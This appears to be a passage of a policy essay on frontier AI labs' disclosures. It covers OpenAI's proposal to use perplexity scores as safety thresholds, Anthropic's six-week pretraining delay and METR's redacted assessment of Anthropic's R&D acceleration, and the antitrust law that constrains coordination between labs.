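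PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that different labs' scores are not directly comparable. Both points are correct, and Pachocki had already conceded most of them. They are reasons not to rank companies by the score, but they don't prevent a company from publishing its own curve. Mowshowitz argues that the trend within one company's models is what matters at first, and tracking it requires no common scale.

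Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow, because many possible schemes for slowing AI could use perplexity. Nathan Calvin suspects that Anthropic has already given METR equivalent scores and had them redacted, though he says he has no inside knowledge.

On 30 November OpenAI repeated the offer in a statement on human control of AI. It called perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared thresholds, and proposed requiring developers to show they can monitor their models before passing the first threshold. It also complained that it makes consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That put OpenAI in the position of a firm in Fudenberg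 and Koh's models that stops without knowing when, or whether, its rival will stop.

OpenAI has still not named a first limit or a date. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's essay of the same day favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, which a qualified agency would set, but it also gives no values. The two companies agree there should be limits but have not agreed on what to measure.

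Anthropic prefers another kind of measure to perplexity, and publishing has the drawback that OpenAI describes. Either could explain why Anthropic does not report perplexity, so a rival should not infer that Anthropic is behind, though it cannot rule that out.

### A delay that outsiders can't time

In that essay Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, he writes in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

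Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentator's post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. But the delay has better support than Amodei's essay alone. Anthropic had already said on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month. The delay had therefore been public for five weeks when Lotz (2026) wrote, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Amodei had revealed it.

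False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. A rival therefore has some reason to believe there was a delay, but much less reason to trust the exact length or purpose Anthropic gives for it. For example, Anthropic could delay a training run because a data centre was late and describe the wait as caution.

Investors and rivals also wanted to hear different things. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks, next to a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors, while the essay presented it as an example for the industry. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, but index funds had to buy the stock the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

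A six-week delay may also set a company back by less than six weeks. If its compute quadruples each year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did, it will have about 17% more compute after six weeks and can start a larger job.

Amodei announced further steps that are even harder to observe. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research into more capable models, though it may use it for safety research. The company decides which work counts as safety research. Amodei would like a law that sets an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

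### What Anthropic showed METR

Anthropic had already allowed closer scrutiny by letting the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

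METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The growth rate on Anthropic's own capability index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

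METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his two reasons for them: the details are commercially sensitive, and they could give others a roadmap for going faster.

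Anthropic let METR publish how fast its development is moving, which discourages competitors, but withheld the causes, which would encourage them. Some information about the causes still got out. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. A rival that reads this knows to look at how Anthropic's researchers use AI.

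The published version also revealed three unreleased models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The oldest had been trained at least three months before METR published on 5 November. Outsiders who looked only at public models had missed part of the trend. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

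METR negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. In Dye's model, a party can hide bad news because outsiders can't tell whether it has any news. But when Anthropic redacts something, METR's readers know that the evidence exists and roughly what it concerns, so they only have to judge why Anthropic held it back.

The visit also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

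The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which was important because a factor of two was relevant to a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No outsider could have found the omission without access to both versions.

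A rival still has to trust METR's conclusions, and METR in turn relied on the records that Anthropic gave it. Evaluators' access may not improve quickly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators the same access as an employee, but according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they are giving less in practice, partly to protect intellectual property.

### Why OpenAI may have published

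OpenAI plausibly made its disclosure in good faith. Pachocki admitted that it would hurt the company competitively, listed the measure's faults, and said that AI-driven research could bring a surge of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. Someone who believed that would want common limits quickly, and somebody has to publish first. His post linked to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay that asked the industry to slow down.

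Revealing the curve helps OpenAI's rivals, but that alone doesn't prove OpenAI is sincere. A signal separates sincere from insincere developers only if it hurts the insincere ones more, and rivals learn the same thing from the curve whatever OpenAI's motives are.

OpenAI may also want to choose the measure that a cap would use. It has tracked perplexity for years and knows its own score, but it can only guess at other companies' scores. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work after pretraining, which a cap on perplexity would not restrict. A limit set slightly below OpenAI's current score would also let it keep everything it has built while stopping a slower rival from overtaking it through pretraining. But if another company already has a better score, the limit would bind that company first. Without the other companies'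 scores, nobody can tell whom a cap would favour.

The timing fits a third motive, to look strong. In late 2025 the same curve would have shown almost three years of little progress in pretraining. OpenAI published it after the curve had turned sharply, and less than three weeks after METR had reported how fast Anthropic was moving. A company that stays quiet until the news is good would have chosen this timing, but so would one that was alarmed by the turn.

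Tech Trenches treats both companies' statements as publicity. It notes that warnings about AI have often come close to a product launch or financing event, but concedes that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate. These companies launch products and raise money so often that almost any warning would fall near a launch or a financing event.

OpenAI's next steps will be better evidence of its motives than its first one. A company that mainly wanted limits would keep publishing when a new model disappoints, let an outsider choose the test text, and accept a different measure if rivals preferred it. One that wanted attention or an advantage would have less reason to do any of these.

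### What competition law allows

Even companies that want to tell each other more may not legally be able to. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of sensitive information between competitors as part of such an agreement. To customers, a pact to hold back better models looks much like a pact to limit output.

A good motive isn't a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and left that question to Congress. The Court also said, in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), that oil companies gained no immunity from officials' tacit approval of their scheme. Signing an accord at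 the White House would therefore not protect AI companies that later agreed a cap among themselves.

The form of the exchange matters. From 1993, the American antitrust agencies offered a safe harbour for surveys of prices and costs in health care. Other industries also used its rules as a guide. The rules required that a third party collect the data, that the data be more than three months old, and that at least five companies contribute to each published statistic, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023.

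Those conditions would suit AI talks badly in any case, because the planned standards body has three members and compute figures are well out of date after three months. A statistic that hides each company's share also can't show whether a company is breaking a limit.

OpenAI avoided some of this risk by publishing its figures to everyone. But a public proposal can also cause legal trouble. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the advertising company Valassis for using an investor call to invite a competitor to end a price war. A call for safety limits is very different, since it doesn't involve prices and anyone can criticise it. Still, a cautious lawyer would probably prefer a company to propose rules to a government rather than terms to a rival.

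Disclosure to an evaluator is easier to defend, because the evaluator can report a conclusion without passing on commercial details. Congress could also authorise an agreement directly. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved under the Act's procedures. Using it for a cap would bring officials into the negotiations, and the companies would have to decide what to reveal to them as well.
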